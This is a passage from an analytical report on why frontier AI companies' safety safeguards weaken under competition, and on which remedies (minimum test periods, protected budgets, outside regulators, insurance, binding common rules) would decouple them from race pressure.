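Leadership is the most obvious alternative explanation to race pressure, because a chief executive who cares little about safety may neglect every safeguard with or without rivals. Companies in the same race have moved in different directions. In the Future of Life Institute's index for July 2025, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, and Meta and xAI a D each. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) reports that a year later Anthropic and OpenAI had kept their grades, Google DeepMind had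 risen to C and Meta to D+, and xAI had fallen to F. The comparison is rough because the institute added indicators in between, but equal pressure on all five companies could not explain the differences.

A leader's fixed priorities cannot explain everything either, since Amodei gave up the pledge to pause in February 2026 but postponed training in November. To separate the effect of leadership from that of race pressure, we would need cases where one changed and the other stayed the same. If a company's safeguards changed after it replaced its chief executive, while its rivals stayed equally close, that would point to leadership. Evidence for race pressure would be the same chief executive restoring long tests soon after the nearest rival fell a year behind.

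Safeguards could also weaken because the number of releases grows faster than the staff who test them. If 20 testers work on four launches a year, each launch gets 260 staff-weeks. If the company hires ten more testers but doubles the number of launches, each launch gets 195, a quarter less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes something similar across the industry, where the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with deployment.

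Comparing launches with the same workload would help show whether workload or race pressure shortens tests. Race pressure is the better explanation if tests are shorter only when a rival is about to launch, and workload is the better explanation if they are equally short at other times. The two are hard to separate completely, since a company may release more models because it is racing. In that case, overworked staff are a coupling factor through which the race affects several safeguards.

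OpenAI defended its shorter tests by saying that automation saves time without missing more problems. One could check this directly by giving human experts several months with a model that had passed a few days of automated tests. If they found nothing important that the automated tests had missed, the shorter schedule did not weaken the safeguard. Automation can explain only changes to evaluation, not why a company would loosen a release threshold or dissolve a safety team.

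Models may also have become too capable for existing tests to assess reliably. If so, evaluators would miss more faults with each generation even with the same time and money, and so would government testers, who have no product to sell. A company could check this by applying the same procedure to successive models with known faults. A company that cannot measure a danger may also rewrite the thresholds that depend on measuring it. Anthropic gave roughly this reason, among others, for its February 2026 policy.

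Selective reporting could make safeguards seem to weaken around launches even if they don't, and it affects good news as well. All three improvements in Anthropic's last row rely largely on the company's own statements, made in the weeks around a share sale that raised $81 billion, according to KTVU. Publishing figures on a fixed schedule, such as quarterly staff numbers and test hours, would avoid both problems. If those figures were no worse near launches than at other times, the apparent co-movement would come from the reporting.

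*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that partly overlaps with race pressure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The burden of proof about safety eventually shifted from people who wanted to launch to people who wanted to postpone, and this didn't require anyone to decide to take a known risk.

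Barkett and colleagues name four mechanisms behind such a drift:

- pressure to produce
- false assurance from past success
- an organisation that keeps warnings from the people who could act on them
- the loss of independent oversight

Only pressure to produce involves competition directly. The failure to pass on warnings resembles how OpenAI handled the message boards its agents used before the attack on Hugging Face.

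If normalization is the cause, safeguards should decline a little after each uneventful launch, even in quiet periods, and recover after an accident. If race pressure is the cause, they should recover when rivals fall behind or slow down. The improvements of late 2026 followed accidents, which favours normalization, but by then OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, had also slowed down because of its pauses. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them exceptionally well, and acknowledge that such cases do not show how often drift ends in failure. A race could also start a drift that continues by itself, in which case ending the race would not be enough to restore the safeguards.

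### Which remedy breaks which link

Some remedies reduce race pressure, while others stop it from reaching a particular safeguard. The earlier example of a changing race gives a sense of their relative value. Competition is intense one sixth of the time, and each of four safeguards fails with probability 0.5 during those periods and 0.02 otherwise.

| Change | Probability that all four safeguards fail |
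|---|---|
| None | 0.0104 |
| Intense periods happen half as often | 0.0052 |
| One safeguard fails 10% of the time regardless of the race | 0.0021 |
| Both of these changes | 0.0010 |

With these invented numbers, separating one safeguard from race pressure does more good than halving the time spent in intense competition, even though it doesn't make that safeguard more reliable on average. This result depends on real separation, which each remedy below achieves only in part.

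Minimum test periods prevent an earlier launch date from shortening the time for testing. A law could require, for example, 30 days between finishing a model and releasing it. The strongest objection is that a developer could wait 30 days and do little testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists this problem in its glossary as Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to pursue a required metric instead of the outcome it was meant to measure. A fixed period also becomes less adequate as models improve faster. The developer would still control the testers' budget, so evaluation would remain partly exposed to the same race pressure as security, thresholds and oversight staff.

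**Protected budgets** keep race pressure from affecting safety staffing. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team shows that an internal pledge is too weak, so someone outside the company would have to check that the money and chips arrived. But a company could still use the rest of its resources to speed up, as the labs did in Gan's model. The labs also raced faster when Gan made safety research more productive, which cancelled 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

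A protected budget also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a launch. Whoever sets the launch date would still control the release thresholds and the staff, who could lose their jobs for objecting. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend a safety organisation that reports through a separate structure and can delay a release without being overruled by the managers who want to ship. They also want every formal safety objection to receive a written answer. These measures would help oversight staff more than money alone, although the company's owners could still abolish the separate structure.

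Under **outside authority**, the person who sets the launch date no longer controls the thresholds. According to Mathur, the law Amodei proposed in November 2026 would let regulators block commercial releases and internal training or use if they judged the risk unacceptable. That would go further than the European Union's powers, which apply once a model is on the market. The law would come closer to passing all four tests of separate governance than any arrangement now in force.

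The best objection is that outsiders depend on the companies for knowledge. Barkett and colleagues point out that expertise in frontier models comes largely from building them, so a regulator may come to rely on the people it supervises. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing developed quickly to compete with a new Airbus. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and managers at the agency overruled their own engineers' concerns. Competition and weak outside oversight both contributed to the crashes of two of the planes, in 2018 and 2019.

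Critics already see such ties in AI. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article, objects that METR received some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This tie is less direct than a contract with the company, such as Accenture's, but a regulator would need rules for both. Barkett and colleagues suggest copying the American board that investigates transport accidents, which is independent of both the industry and its regulator and publishes its findings in full.

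An insurer could provide some of the same authority. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, so that insurers would insist on minimum protections. However, insurers have little accident data to set prices with, and they also compete for customers. With either a regulator or an insurer, evaluation, security and oversight staff would stay coupled inside the company. Thresholds would also stay coupled to the extent that the regulator or insurer relied on the company's own tests.

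**Rules that bind every rival** reduce race pressure itself. In Gan's main scenario, a shared rule that delayed the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. The White House Accord has no such effect in the model, because it audits safety but leaves each lab free to go as fast as before.

Verification is the hardest part. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 nuclear test treaty banned only tests that other countries could detect from a distance. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei sees embedded evaluators as the answer, but the first ones have less access than an employee, and China has not agreed to admit any.

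Common rules could also keep out newcomers, which is The American Conservative's main complaint. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards raise investment in safety, but that strict ones cut profits and might drive a provider out of the market. Having fewer competitors might not reduce safety. In Gan's model, two racing labs have a 53% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for three. The model assumes the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs, and it leaves out the other harms to customers and the public when two companies control a market.

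Gan also considers ending the race by having every lab publish its capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and in the model they all slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, publication would be delayed, and foreign rivals would get the findings too. Security is also the one safeguard a racing company wants to keep, because it protects the company's secret research, and publishing that research would remove this reason to keep it.

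A common rule would make rivals' launches matter less, but if a single executive still controlled the safeguards, a shortage of cash or a demand from investors could weaken all four together.
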